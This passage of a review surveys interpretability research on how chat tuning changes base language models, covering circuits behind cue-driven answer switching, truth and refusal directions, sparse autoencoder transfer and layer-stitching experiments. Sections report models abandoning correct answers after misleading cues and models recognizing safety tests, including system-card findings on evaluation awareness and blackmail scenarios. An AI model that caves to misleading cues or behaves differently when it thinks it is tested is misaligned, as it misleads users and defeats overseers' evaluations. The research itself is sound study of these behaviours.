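*Many Biases, One Circuit* (Gupta, Zhang and Jin, 2026) is the most direct test of whether these findings extend to full chat tuning. It follows one circuit, stage by stage, through the checkpoints of Tulu 3 and OLMo 2. In the behaviour it examines, which resembles the one Chen and colleagues studied, a model that knows the right answer switches to a wrong one after a misleading cue, such as a user's guess, an invented earlier answer or an irrelevant fact about one of the options.

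In Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Gemma 2 9B, resetting eight attention heads to their states without the cue reversed 69% to 92% of the switches, while resetting eight random heads reversed at most 8%. To check whether chat tuning had built the behaviour into these heads, Gupta and colleagues copied some of their weights from the base model into the chat model. The chat model's answers hardly changed, so the difference between the models must lie elsewhere.

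Part of the difference came from the conversation format. Four of the six base models tested rarely answered correctly in a chat template, so they had few correct answers to abandon and looked resistant to cues. In plain text, which both base and chat models can read, chat tuning reduced switching in four of the six families. This doesn't contradict Chen and colleagues, who measured how much of an opinion's influence each head carries on questions where both models give in, not how often the models give in.

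A base model needed very little training to follow cues in a chat. Gupta and colleagues fine-tuned the Llama base model on about 200 ordinary assistant examples, none of which contained a misleading cue. In chat format, it then switched at least as often as the Tulu checkpoint trained on 939,000 examples. The same eight heads found in Llama's chat model accounted for 54% to 73% of the switches.

Placing eight ordinary chat turns before the question had part of this effect even without training. The base model then switched for 46% of the questions it answered correctly in both conditions. When the same eight texts had no chat roles, it switched for none of them. This is close to what the selection account predicts, since on that account the circuit comes from pretraining and cues that a conversation is under way bring it into use.

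Reinforcement learning then increased the influence of the cues. Between the DPO checkpoint and the final one, the probability a cue adds to the wrong answer grew in 12 of 13 comparisons. To locate the change, Gupta and colleagues ran each checkpoint with the other's attention patterns in six middle layers. In Tulu 3 8B and OLMo 2 7B, this moved the influence of a user's guess 61% to 73% of the way to the other checkpoint's level. In Tulu, the first set of control layers failed their preset standard because some of the random sets included a layer from the circuit. A second set of controls that excluded this layer passed.

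### From toy tasks to preference training at scale

The best-supported part of the thin-wrapper claim is that fine-tuning usually leaves old mechanisms in place. This holds for letter counting in toy models, for toxicity in four base models after DPO, and for several circuits in chat models with 7 to 14 billion parameters. The evidence is against the idea that the addition sits near the output. DPO spread its changes across the layers, the opinion heads act well before the answer appears, and reinforcement learning changed how the middle layers direct attention. A wrapper at the end of the network seems specific to toy tasks, or at least to training with a convenient shortcut.

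Evidence on larger models is still limited. Gupta and colleagues tested Tulu 3 at 70 billion parameters and found no change in the influence of cues during reinforcement learning. But that stage had changed the weights 45 times less than in the 8-billion-parameter model, so the result is weak evidence about heavier training. The training recipe also matters, since cues have clearly less influence on Meta's chat model than on Tulu 3 8B, even though both come from the same base model. The open models in these studies are mostly from 2024, and nobody has published a comparable test of the long reinforcement learning used to train today's leading systems.

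The studies are also better at finding what stayed the same than what is new. Each begins with a known behaviour, identifies the components behind it in one model and looks for them in the other, so it would miss a mechanism that chat tuning built for some other purpose. Even for a single behaviour, Prakash and colleagues found the extra heads in the arithmetic models only because they searched those models again from scratch. Gupta and colleagues therefore limit their claim to the circuit they identified, and allow that post-training may have changed other parts of the model.

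## Refusal, truth and test recognition before and after tuning

Circuit studies compare the parts of a network that produce one behaviour. For a concept such as truth or refusal, researchers can instead find the direction that represents it in each model and check whether the two directions match. This requires only a set of contrasting prompts, not a trained dictionary.

### Finding one direction in two models

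To find a direction for truth, a researcher runs the base model on a set $A$ of true statements and a set $B$ of false ones. For each statement $x$, the researcher records the activation $h(x)$ at one layer and token position, then subtracts the two averages:

$$t = \frac{1}{|A|}\sum_{x \in A} h(x) \;-\; \frac{1}{|B|}\sum_{x \in B} h(x)$$

This is called a difference-of-means direction. Repeating the procedure on the chat model gives a second direction, and the cosine similarity between the two measures how closely they match, where 1 means the directions are identical.

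Two random directions in the 4,096 dimensions of Llama 3.1 8B's residual stream almost always have a cosine within 0.05 of zero. Directions vary with the prompts used to build them, even within the same model. *RAS* (2026) built refusal directions from five different prompt sets in one Llama model and found an average cosine of 0.94 between them. A cosine of 0.94 between two models is therefore not evidence of change if the prompts also differed. If the prompts were identical, a smaller gap from 1 can reflect a real change.

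The researcher then tries the base model's direction in the chat model, either as a probe that classifies the chat model's activations or as a steering vector. If the cosine between the two models' directions is 0.2, steering with the base model's vector moves the chat model's activations a fifth as far along the chat model's own direction as a vector of the same length in that direction would. The base model's vector may still work if later layers also respond to the rest of it.

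### Knowledge, truth and confidence

In *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*, Du, Li and colleagues (2025) made four such comparisons, mainly on Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B. They compared each base model with its developer's Instruct version and with a version trained only with supervised fine-tuning (SFT).

They used patching to find where a model stores factual knowledge. They paired statements such as "The city of Paris is in France" and "The city of Seattle is in France", copied the model's state at one layer and token from its run on the true statement into its run on the false one, and measured how far the answer moved towards "TRUE". Repeating this for every layer and token gives a map of where the copied state affects the answer. On seven sets of statements, the maps of the base and tuned Llama models correlated at about 0.98 or higher.

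These correlations mostly reflect the few strongest positions, because Du and colleagues first set every effect in the lower half of the range to zero. On two of the seven sets, the largest difference at a single position was still half the scale. But the overall pattern also held for Mistral and for facts taken from the fine-tuning data.

States patched from the base model into the tuned model almost always worked, while states patched the other way often failed. Du and colleagues conclude that tuning keeps the old representations of knowledge usable and develops new ones. However, a failed patch doesn't show which part of the state caused the failure, so what is new may not represent the fact being tested.

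The truth direction carried over in both tests. For each set of statements in this table, they computed the direction from the other five sets and applied it to Llama 3.1 8B Instruct:

| Statements about | Probe accuracy, Instruct direction | Probe accuracy, base direction | Steering effect, Instruct direction | Steering effect, base direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cities | 94.7% | 95.9% | 0.88 | 0.90 |
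| Spanish–English translations | 95.2% | 98.9% | 0.84 | 0.81 |
| Inventors | 88.7% | 92.2% | 0.71 | 0.72 |
| Classes of animals | 98.8% | 96.5% | 0.79 | 0.83 |
| Symbols of elements | 96.2% | 95.1% | 0.73 | 0.77 |
| General facts | 82.5% | 80.9% | 0.62 | 0.66 |

The steering effect is how far steering shifts the model's preference between "TRUE" and "FALSE", as a share of the largest possible shift. The base model's direction steered the Instruct model slightly better than the Instruct model's own direction did on five of the six sets. This is good evidence that tuning did not change the direction, at least for short, unambiguous statements that follow four worked examples. It does not show whether a chat model reports what it represents as true.

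Du and colleagues examined whether entropy neurons explain why tuned models differ in confidence from base models. These neurons make a model more or less certain of its predictions, with little effect on how it ranks them. Du and colleagues identified them as last-layer neurons with large output weights that favour no particular token. The base and tuned models had largely the same entropy neurons, with similar weights, so they conclude that these neurons don't explain the difference in confidence.

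The test doesn't fully support that conclusion, because a neuron's effect also depends on how active it is, which its output weights don't show. In Lee and colleagues' toxicity experiment, preference training made the toxic neurons less active while leaving their weights almost unchanged. The same could happen to entropy neurons.

### Refusal directions before and after tuning

Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) found in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* that refusal depends largely on one direction in each of 13 open chat models with up to 72 billion parameters. Du and colleagues computed refusal directions from 128 harmful and 128 harmless requests. In Llama 3.1 8B, the base model's direction had very low cosine similarity with the directions of both tuned models.

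They then added the directions while the models answered 100 harmless requests, and counted an answer as a refusal if it opened with a phrase such as "I can't". Without an added direction, the models refused at most 1% of the requests. With their own directions, both tuned models refused all of them. With the base model's direction, the base model refused 59%, the SFT model 85% and the Instruct model only 8%.

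Du and colleagues summarize this as limited transfer from base to tuned models, but 85% is hard to call limited. That result also shows that cosine similarity can be a poor predictor of an effect. The SFT model comes from the Tulu project and the Instruct model from Meta, so the drop from 85% to 8% can't be attributed to the training stages that follow SFT. The two models can still share a direction, since the Tulu direction made Meta's model refuse 98% of the harmless requests.

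Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024) had earlier tried the opposite transfer, from chat to base, in *Base LLMs refuse too*. They were testing the common assumption that models learn to refuse only during chat tuning. They gave 100 harmful requests to three base models (Qwen 1.5 0.5B, Gemma 2 9B and LLaMA 1 7B) and to their chat versions. The base models refused 48% on average and the chat models 90%. Both groups refused 3% of harmless requests, so the base models were not refusing at random.

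Adding the refusal direction from either the base or the chat model raised the base models' refusal rate on harmful requests to over 88%, and also made them refuse harmless ones. For Qwen and Gemma, Kissane and colleagues conclude that chat tuning reinforces a mechanism the base model already has.

Differences in method may explain why Du and colleagues, unlike Kissane and colleagues, still found weak transfer when they extended their refusal tests to the same Qwen and Gemma models. The two experiments mostly transferred directions in opposite ways. A base model can respond to the chat model's direction even if that direction does not separate harmful from harmless prompts in the base model. Kissane and colleagues also adjusted the steering strength, while Du and colleagues added each direction at its natural length, so a short base direction could have seemed ineffective.

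The base model's direction might also be a blurred version of the chat model's. The averages compare harmful with harmless requests, and a base model refuses only about half of the harmful ones. Suppose each direction combines a signal for harmful content with a perpendicular signal for refusing, weighted by the difference in refusal rates: 0.48 − 0.03 = 0.45 in the base model and 0.90 − 0.03 = 0.87 in the chat model. If the two signals have equal strength, then

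$$\cos = \frac{1 + 0.45 \times 0.87}{\sqrt{1 + 0.45^2}\,\sqrt{1 + 0.87^2}} \approx 0.96$$

No other ratio of strengths brings the cosine below 0.94. This simple kind of blurring therefore cannot explain a very low cosine, so tuning must have changed something else about how the model separates these prompts.

### Where base models learn to refuse

Qwen 1.5 and Gemma 2 were released after ChatGPT, so their pretraining text may contain chatbot refusals. Readers of the post also pointed out that Qwen2's developers deliberately included instruction data in pretraining, and suspected the same of Qwen 1.5. A base model trained on such data has in effect already had some chat tuning.

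LLaMA 1 is the useful case because its pretraining data predate ChatGPT. It also refused about half of the harmful requests, but its answers were short and blunt, while its chat version moralized at length. Steering it with its own refusal direction often produced what Kissane and colleagues call incompetent refusals, in which it claims not to understand the request or be able to help. They suspect that tuning changed refusal more in this model than in the other two, though LLaMA 1 is also less capable.

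A comment under the post reports an informal test of Pythia 12B, a base model trained on the Pile. The model refused 13% of harmful requests when plain "User" and "Assistant" labels marked the turns. When a two-sentence introduction described a chat with a helpful AI assistant, it refused all of them, though often incompetently. The introduction raised the refusal rate more than chat tuning did on average in the three main models. The selection account predicts this result, but a refusal from a confused model is weak evidence that it has a concept of harm.

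Nguyen, Dras and Naseem (2026) show in *Beyond Shallow Alignment* that the refusal direction also depends on the tuning method. They trained the base versions of Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 2 9B and Qwen3 8B in three ways: ordinary SFT, SFT on answers that first reason about safety, and ORPO, a form of preference training. Each method produced a refusal direction different from the base model's and from those of the other two methods. The ordinary SFT and ORPO directions were closer to each other than to the reasoning one, and the cosine similarity between them fell from 0.8 to 0.72 in Gemma's late layers.

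Nguyen and colleagues attribute these differences to the training objective and not just the data. But the data were not fully matched, since ORPO used 11,179 prompts and the other methods used 20,000. Even so, the reasoning version stands out from the others in all three families.

Treating refusal as a single direction is a simplification. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) derived directions from 11 kinds of prompt in Gemma 2 9B's chat model, and the directions fell into two groups, one for safety and content policy and one for badly posed tasks. The direction for one safety category had cosines between 0.55 and 0.89 with the other ten. Different kinds of refusal can therefore lower the cosine considerably even within the same model, and a base model's incompetent refusals may well be of a different kind from a chat model's principled ones.

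### Reading a chat model with the base model's dictionary

Sparse autoencoders let researchers ask the same question about thousands of directions at once. In *SAEs (usually) Transfer Between Base and Chat Models*, Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024) trained autoencoders on the middle layers of base models, then used them to reconstruct the chat models' activations. In Mistral 7B Instruct, replacing the real activations with the base autoencoder's reconstruction raised the next-token loss from 1.70 to 1.80, compared with 1.78 for an autoencoder trained on the chat model. The base autoencoder captured 61% of the variance, compared with 69% for the chat autoencoder.

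Results were similar for Qwen 1.5 0.5B. The method failed on the first version of Gemma 2B, whose weights had changed more than usual during chat tuning. It also failed on tokens with extremely large activations, mainly the token that marks the start of a text. These were fewer than 1% of tokens, and Kissane and colleagues left them out of most measurements. In Mistral, training on another 5 million tokens of the chat model's activations fixed the failure on these tokens, compared with the 800 million tokens used to train from scratch.

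They took the results as a sign that the residual streams of base and chat models are often very similar. Later findings limit this conclusion to the text they mostly used, the Pile. The crosscoder studies found that many of Gemma 2 2B's chat-only features, including those for refusal, activate on template tokens, which such text doesn't contain. Reconstruction can also be good on average but miss a rare feature that strongly affects behaviour.

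Developers nonetheless rely on this kind of transfer in much larger models. Wang and colleagues found the toxic persona with an autoencoder trained only on GPT-4o's base model, using 136 billion tokens.

### What a matching direction leaves open

If a probe trained on one model also works on the other, both models separate the same examples along the same direction. If steering along that direction also works in both, their later layers can respond to it similarly. But the researcher chose the examples and the steering strength, so neither test shows which inputs activate the concept in ordinary use, or how much the model then relies on it.

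The subtraction also hides one kind of change completely. Let $\bar h_A$ and $\bar h_B$ be the average activations on the two sets of prompts, and suppose that tuning adds the same vector $c$ to every activation:

$$(\bar h_A + c) - (\bar h_B + c) = \bar h_A - \bar h_B$$

The direction stays the same even if the constant $c$ pushes every prompt towards a refusal. Such constant pushes accounted for most of the effect of preference training on toxicity, and for the readable traces of narrow fine-tuning. Cosine similarity also ignores length, so tuning could double the distance between true and false statements and still leave a cosine of 1.

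A preserved direction is therefore good evidence that tuning didn't reorganize that concept, but it doesn't distinguish between the other two accounts. The selection account concerns what triggers a concept, so testing it requires measuring activations on many ordinary prompts before and after tuning.

### Recognizing a test

Developers worry that a model may behave better when it detects a safety test. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026) tracked the representation of being tested through four published checkpoints of the 7- and 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 models: the base model, SFT, DPO and Think, the version trained to reason.

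Researchers built a direction for test recognition from 16 pairs of prompts that differ only in their framing, such as "You are talking to a real user:" and "You are talking to an AI evaluator:". They then checked whether it separates real user conversations from the questions of an honesty benchmark. They measured the probability that a random conversation scores higher than a random benchmark question, where 0.5 is chance. At the best layer, this probability was above 0.7 for every checkpoint, including the base models. It rose after supervised fine-tuning and then stayed about level.

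SFT apparently set the direction, and neither DPO nor the reasoning training changed it much. The cosine between the base model's direction and those of the later checkpoints was 0.72 at 7 billion parameters and 0.83 at 32 billion, while any two of the later checkpoints had a cosine of at least 0.998. Heidari and colleagues took the activation at the last token of the formatted prompt, so part of the difference from the base model may come from the chat format, which the base model was not tuned on.

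What the models wrote followed a different course. GPT-5.4 graded 3,000 answers from each checkpoint for signs that the model thought it was being tested:

| Checkpoint | 7B: any sign | 7B: explicit or stronger | 32B: any sign | 32B: explicit or stronger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 0.5% | 0.3% | 0.9% | 0.5% |
| SFT | 3.7% | 0.2% | 3.4% | 0.1% |
| DPO | 2.5% | 0.2% | 3.8% | 0.1% |
| Think | 3.2% | 0.2% | 6.1% | 0.1% |

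Heidari and colleagues describe an increase after SFT, but it consists entirely of answers graded "weak or ambiguous". Explicit remarks were, if anything, rarer after tuning, though no checkpoint had more than 16. In the 32B Think model, the increase occurred without any movement of the direction, so the direction can stay fixed while the model's answers change.

The direction also did not predict individual answers. Across all models and layers, the correlation between a prompt's position along it and the grade of the answer stayed below 0.19, about the same as for random directions. The benchmark questions also differ from the conversations in topic, style and length, and choosing the best layer after seeing the results inflates the scores. The base models do seem to contain something that separates tests from conversations, but it may be closer to recognizing text that looks like an exam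 question than to a belief about their own situation.

### Feature comparisons in system cards

Commercial model developers have started publishing similar comparisons in system cards, the safety reports released with their models. For Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card*, researchers trained a sparse autoencoder on one snapshot from post-training, checked that it reconstructed other snapshots equally well, and measured which features became more active between an early snapshot and the final model. Both snapshots were taken after pretraining, so the comparison can't show what the base model already contained.

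On scenarios designed to tempt the model into misconduct, the ten features that grew most included several for artificial content (fake or suspicious material, fiction and machine-generated text). A feature for discussions of AI safety also grew. In one set of scenarios, Anthropic measured the features only on the prompts, so the increase there can't come from the model's own remarks about being tested.

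Other features became less active on these scenarios, including one for mystical and often harmful AI personas. On questions about the model's opinions, activity fell most in a feature for an AI reflecting on itself.

These top-ten lists are more mixed than the highlights suggest, and include features for word fragments, colons in data files and JavaScript code. Anthropic had also trained the model on scenarios much like one of the test sets, so part of the growth may come from the model's familiarity with that kind of scenario.

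The control texts are more informative about the three accounts. Feature activity hardly changed on ordinary pretraining documents but changed a great deal on random chat questions, mostly in features for the format of the conversation, such as the colon after "Human". This fits the selection account, in which old features become active in new contexts, although an autoencoder trained on a single snapshot is likely to miss new features.

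The pattern was different in the next large model, Claude Opus 4.5. In its system card, Anthropic reports that features for storytelling grew on the misconduct scenarios, while features for AI self-reflection and for refusing harmful instructions shrank on a blackmail scenario. Anthropic calls the significance unclear and suggests that the model may increasingly treat such scenarios as low-stakes fiction. On a sample of reinforcement learning transcripts, features for test recognition and deception did not grow substantially.

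The UK government's AI Security Institute also tested an early version of Opus 4.5. Without reasoning, the model mentioned being tested in 12.7% of cases, compared with 26.5% for Sonnet 4.5. Although it mentioned tests less often, it was 2 to 3 percentage points better at telling them from real use when asked directly.

According to Anthropic's June 2026 system card for Claude Sonnet 5, the model comments on being tested significantly more often than earlier models did, and its internal representations largely distinguish tests from real use. Anthropic has so far found only modest effects of this on the model's behaviour.

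## Where in the network the change takes effect

Chat tuning can leave a direction intact while changing when or for what purpose the model uses it. To find where such a change takes effect, researchers can build hybrids that run part of the computation from the base model and part from the chat model, then check which model each hybrid resembles. Three preprints from 2026 do this by exchanging blocks of layers, the states at chosen token positions, or the stored states of a whole prompt. They are the most direct tests so far of the output-filter account, which predicts that the change takes effect in the last layers.

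### Four combinations of early and late layers

The cross-patching test that Zhou ran on five pairs of base and chat models cuts each network at about 60% of its depth. The layers below the cut produce a set of states $U$, and the layers above it, $L$, turn those states into a prediction. Each part can come from either model, which gives four combinations. For each one, the test measures the margin at the first point where the two models prefer different next tokens:

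$$Y(U, L) = \text{logit}(t_{\text{chat}}) - \text{logit}(t_{\text{base}})$$

where $t_{\text{chat}}$ is the token the chat model prefers and $t_{\text{base}}$ the one the base model prefers. Swapping in the chat model's late layers has one effect on the base model's states and another on the chat model's own:

$$\Delta_{\text{base}} = Y(U_{\text{base}}, L_{\text{chat}}) - Y(U_{\text{base}}, L_{\text{base}})$$

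$$\Delta_{\text{chat}} = Y(U_{\text{chat}}, L_{\text{chat}}) - Y(U_{\text{chat}}, L_{\text{base}})$$

$$C = \Delta_{\text{chat}} - \Delta_{\text{base}}$$

For a pure output filter, $C$ would be zero. A positive $C$ means that they depend on the chat model's earlier computation.

The average effect was 0.759 logits on base states and 2.439 on chat states, so $C$ is 1.680. The chat model's late layers multiplied the odds of its token over the base model's token by about 11 when they received their usual input, but by only about 2 when they received the base model's states. $C$ was positive in every pair, from 1.25 in Llama 3.1 8B to 2.53 in Mistral 7B. In the largest model, Qwen2.5 32B, it was 1.30.

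The late layers changed the most probable token in 48.6% of cases on base states, nearly as often as on chat states (52.9%). But they made the chat model's token the most probable in only 22.3% of cases on base states, compared with 51.3% on chat states. More than half of the changes on base states therefore led to some other token.

The late layers may simply be malfunctioning on unfamiliar input. Zhou rotated one model's states to line up with the other's as closely as possible, and $C$ hardly changed (1.609 before, 1.615 after), which rules out a simple mismatch of coordinates. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) uses a stricter control in a study of addition problems. It inserts a state from another checkpoint's run on a problem with the opposite carry, then subtracts the effect of inserting that checkpoint's state for the original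 problem, so any damage from the exchange itself should cancel. The experiment showed no sign that post-training had changed how the model represents a carry, but it used only 15 pairs of problems, and the inserted states failed the study's preset tests for changing the answer.

Zhou's result doesn't depend on exactly where the network is cut. $C$ was positive at all seven depths tested, ranging from 1.67 with a cut at 40% of the depth to 0.34 when only the final layer was swapped. The result depends more on the choice of token. At randomly chosen later disagreements, $C$ was 56% of its value at the first disagreement, so 1.680 overstates the dependence at a typical disagreement. The test doesn't apply to tokens where the models agree.

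The prompts in this test contained no chat template, so the dependence on earlier layers can't come only from template tokens, where many of Gemma 2 2B's chat-only features are active. A test with the template might well find a larger dependence.

### Different descendants of one base model

Zhou also compared models that developers had trained from the same base model, Llama 3.1 8B, using 1,400 prompts and a cut at layer 19 of 32:

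| Descendant of Llama 3.1 8B | $C$ in logits |
|---|---|
| OpenMath2 (mathematics) | −0.54 |
| Further pretraining on code | 0.00 |
| Further pretraining on biomedical text | 0.02 |
| Tulu 3 after SFT | 0.46 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama (reasoning) | 1.39 |
| Meta's chat model | 1.57 |
| Hermes 3 (chat) | 1.65 |
| Tulu 3 after DPO | 1.73 |
| Tulu 3 after all stages | 2.20 |

In OpenMath2, the most surprising case, the late layers have a large effect on mathematics prompts, and this effect hardly depends on the layers before them. Zhou suggests that the base model's early layers may already supply useful candidates for the next step of a solution, so that the late layers only have to select among them.

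The two models with further pretraining also learned from it, since their loss on new text from their fields fell by almost 5%. So further training doesn't produce a high $C$ by itself, though these runs were small compared with the training of a released chat model.

In the Tulu series, almost three quarters of the rise in $C$ after SFT comes between the SFT and DPO checkpoints. Zhou warns against concluding from this that preference training ties the late layers to the early ones. Each checkpoint first disagrees with the base model at different tokens. $C$ is also measured in absolute logits, so it would grow if later training increased every late effect in proportion. Checking this would require both late effects for each stage, but Zhou lists only their difference.

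### The same answers requested by a new code

Released models differ in many ways at once, so Zhou trained two low-rank adapters on data that differed only in how the prompts specified the output format. Both adapters learned to give the same answers to the same problems in four formats: plain text, JSON, XML and text spelled backwards. One adapter's prompts specified the format in ordinary words, while the other's used an invented code such as "::DAX::", which means nothing to the base model. Zhou trained each adapter on 1,928 examples, and both produced the right format on at least 99.8% of new prompts.

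| Base model | Training run | $C$, ordinary words | $C$, invented code | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B | 1 | 0.83 | 3.88 | 3.05 |
| Qwen3 4B | 2 | 0.37 | 9.87 | 9.50 |
| Qwen3 4B | 3 | 1.58 | 5.71 | 4.13 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1 | −4.55 | −2.45 | 2.09 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 2 | −6.22 | −2.50 | 3.72 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 3 | −3.82 | 2.91 | 6.73 |

The code raised $C$ in all six comparisons, by an average of 5.56 logits in Qwen and 4.18 in Llama. Zhou thinks a familiar instruction already brings up the right format in the base model's early layers, so the new late layers can work with it, but the early layers must first learn what a code means.

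The negative values for Llama mean that the tuned late layers had more effect on the base model's states than on the tuned model's states. This can happen when the tuned early layers have already determined the answer. The base model's late layers then produce the right format too, so replacing them with the tuned ones adds little.

The averages depend partly on which wrong token the margin uses for comparison. Zhou changed this choice before combining the runs because the original rule had picked different tokens for the two kinds of prompt. When only the right token's logit is used, the average difference is 4.13 in Llama but 2.15 in Qwen, where the confidence interval almost reaches zero. The Qwen result is therefore less secure than its larger average suggests.

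The experiment suggests a plausible reason why chat models have a high $C$. They have to learn when to behave as an assistant from cues that may have had little or no connection to that behavior in pretraining. Zhou didn't test this explanation on a real chat model.

### When the answer ignores what the model represents

Laubrock studies the same question using judgments with known correct answers. A model can represent the information it needs and still answer badly, as the probes showed for authorship. Laubrock asks whether chat tuning changes the representation or the step from representation to answer, which Laubrock calls the readout.

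In the main experiment, six base models and their chat versions judged whether German texts came from a person or an AI. Each text's score is the log probability of the answer "KI" (AI) minus that of "Mensch" (human). Laubrock measures how well the scores separate the texts with a quantity from signal detection theory called sensitivity:

$$d' = \sqrt{2}\; z(\text{AUC})$$

AUC is the probability that a random AI text gets a higher score than a random human one, and $z$ converts this probability to a position on the normal distribution. A $d'$ of 0 is chance, and 1 means the scores put about 76% of such pairs in the right order. Negative values mean the scores tend to rank the pairs the wrong way round, with about 24% in the right order at −1. A general bias towards answering "human" lowers all scores equally, so it leaves $d'$ unchanged.

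| Texts | Number | Median $d'$ of the probes | Average change in the answers' $d'$ after chat tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat messages, cut to 25 words | 300 | 1.35 | −0.19 |
| Segments of local newspaper articles | 103 | 2.66 | −0.42 |
| Summaries of textbook chapters | 238 | 3.70 | −0.41 |

The average change was −0.34. For a model that started at chance, this would reduce the share of correctly ordered pairs from 50% to about 40%. All six families declined on average, two of them only slightly. Averaged over the original prompt and two other wordings, the change was −0.29, but only 8 of the 18 combinations of model and text type declined with all three.

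This decline is mostly in the preferences behind the answers. In 23 of 36 conditions, the models gave the same answer to more than 95% of the texts, so a user would rarely notice the change.

Classifiers that only counted words matched or beat the probes, so the probes may show little more than that the models represent vocabulary and style. When Laubrock trained probes on the newspaper texts and applied them to the chat messages, they ranked the messages the wrong way round. The models seem to represent cues whose meaning depends on the kind of text, rather than a single concept of AI authorship that their answers fail to express.

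Chat tuning also changed how strongly the models responded to a stated proportion of AI texts. When the prompt raises this proportion from 20% to 80%, an ideal judge should shift the log-odds of every answer by $\ln 16 = 2.77$. The base models shifted by 0.18 to 1.40. After tuning, five of the six shifted by 3.67 to 10.93. Part of this increase occurs because the chat models give more extreme scores in general, but in most families the stated proportion also gained influence relative to the texts.

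### Early weights and late positions

To find the source of the decline in authorship judgments, Laubrock used model stitching, which joins the lower layers of one checkpoint to the upper layers of another. This exchanges the same parts as Zhou's test but measures a judgment over many texts instead of the margin between two tokens. These are the results for Apertus 1.5 8B, which has 32 layers, on the textbook summaries:

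| Model | $d'$ of the answers |
|---|---|
| Base model | 0.43 |
| SFT checkpoint | −0.04 |
| First 8 layers from the base model, the rest from SFT | 0.59 |
| First 8 layers from SFT, the rest from the base model | −0.50 |
| First layer from SFT, the rest from the base model | 0.73 |

With eight layers exchanged, each hybrid's judgments resembled those of the model that supplied its lower layers. If tuning had added an output filter, they would have resembled those of the model that supplied the upper layers. In OLMo 2 7B, the first six SFT layers were enough to produce the whole decline, and restoring the first 16 base layers removed it.

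However, several hybrids scored outside the range of their two parents. In the table, one judges clearly worse than either parent and two judge better. Laubrock found this reliably in 6 of 18 Apertus hybrids and 4 of 18 OLMo 2 hybrids. When the same checkpoints judged statements of general fact, only one of 28 hybrids did this, so stitching doesn't disrupt the models in general. But those judgments were far from chance, and a small disturbance can easily reorder the texts when judgments are near chance. On the short chat messages, early base layers again removed most or all of the effect of SFT, but it took 16 SFT layers, not 8, to produce it. There is therefore good evidence that the early layers matter, but much weaker evidence for the exact layer numbers.

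Laubrock then patched states at selected positions in the prompt, which consists of an instruction, the text, a question and the cue "Antwort:" (answer). At layer 16, exchanging the states after the text transferred the whole difference, while exchanging the states of the text changed almost nothing in either model. Inserting SFT states after the text lowered the Apertus base model's value from 0.43 to −0.42, and inserting base states there raised the SFT model's value from −0.04 to 0.41. At lower layers, exchanging the text's states transferred part of the difference in Apertus but none in OLMo 2.

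A patch at layer 16 includes everything that earlier layers have gathered at those positions. The patch shows where the difference is by that layer, and the stitching results suggest that the difference began in earlier layers.

Probes gave a similar result. Those trained on one checkpoint's text positions worked almost as well on the other's, but at the last position of the prompt, probes lost 0.7 to 1.9 in $d'$ in the upper third of the network. Chat tuning therefore changed the states that lead directly to the answer much more than those of the text, although many text probes were so close to perfect that the test was unlikely to detect a change there.

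On the textbook summaries, nearly all the decline in both models came during SFT. In Zhou's Tulu series, by contrast, most of the rise in $C$ came after SFT. The results are compatible because Zhou averages over the tokens on which the models disagree, while Laubrock tracks one judgment that training after SFT may not have affected.

### Learning to use "not"

On another task, chat tuning improved the answers. Laubrock asked the models whether statements such as "The city of Bokaro is not in China" were true. Probes separated true from false negated statements perfectly or almost perfectly in every model, but some base models gave poor answers. The highest possible $d'$ here is 4.54:

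| Model | Base model | After SFT | Final chat model |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 7B | 0.80 | 3.36 | 3.10 |
| Apertus 1.5 8B | −0.88 | 4.54 | 4.54 |
| OLMo 3 7B Think | 4.54 | 3.77 | 3.80 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.06 | no checkpoint | 3.46 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 1.97 | no checkpoint | 4.54 |
| Qwen3 8B | 4.54 | no checkpoint | 4.54 |

In the OLMo 2 and Apertus base models, a probe trained on simple statements scored false negated statements above true ones ($d'$ of −1.28 and −1.43). The probe seems to track whether the city and the country belong together, regardless of the word "not". After SFT, the same kind of probe ranked the negated statements correctly (0.69 and 3.05).

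Stitching placed this repair mainly in layers 9 to 16, later than the change in authorship judgments but well before the output. In the patching experiments, the positions after the statement carried the repair by the middle of the network in all four models tested. At lower layers, Laubrock inserted only the tuned model's states for the statement itself into the base model. At the best layer, this transferred 82% of the repair in OLMo 2, 45% in Gemma 3 12B, 23% in Apertus and 19% in Gemma 3 4B. The Gemma figures are less reliable because those base models assigned only about a fifth to a quarter of their probability to the two answer words.

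In OLMo 2, then, SFT changed the representation of the statement, and the base model's upper layers could use the new representation correctly. The effect was nearly as large (75%) when the statement came before the question, so the model was not just interpreting the statement in light of the task. This is an exception to the idea that chat tuning changes only how the model uses its representations.

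### Two thousand labelled examples

Laubrock searched the SFT data of OLMo 2, about 939,000 conversations, and found 2,685 requests to judge whether statements were true or false but none to judge whether a text came from an AI. Apertus's data showed the same pattern. Tuning improved the first judgment and worsened the second, perhaps because tuning only improves a judgment when the data include examples of it.

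To test this, Laubrock fine-tuned the OLMo 2 base model on 20,000 ordinary conversations, with or without 1,994 judgments of German news articles. This table gives the $d'$ of the answers, averaged over three runs, with the developers' own SFT checkpoint for comparison:

| Texts judged | Conversations only | With correct labels | With random labels | Developers' SFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New articles of the same kind | −0.30 | 4.28 | 0.13 | −0.14 |
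| Local newspaper segments | −0.06 | 2.18 | −0.06 | −0.54 |
| Textbook summaries | −0.12 | 1.39 | 0.03 | −0.50 |
| Short chat messages | 0.04 | −0.58 | −0.21 | 0.38 |

Training on correct labels greatly improved the model's judgments of newspaper and textbook passages, including text from AI models that had not written the training articles. Training on an unrelated yes-or-no judgment about the same articles did not. Probe results at the text positions changed very little, so the model had mainly learned to use information it already represented.

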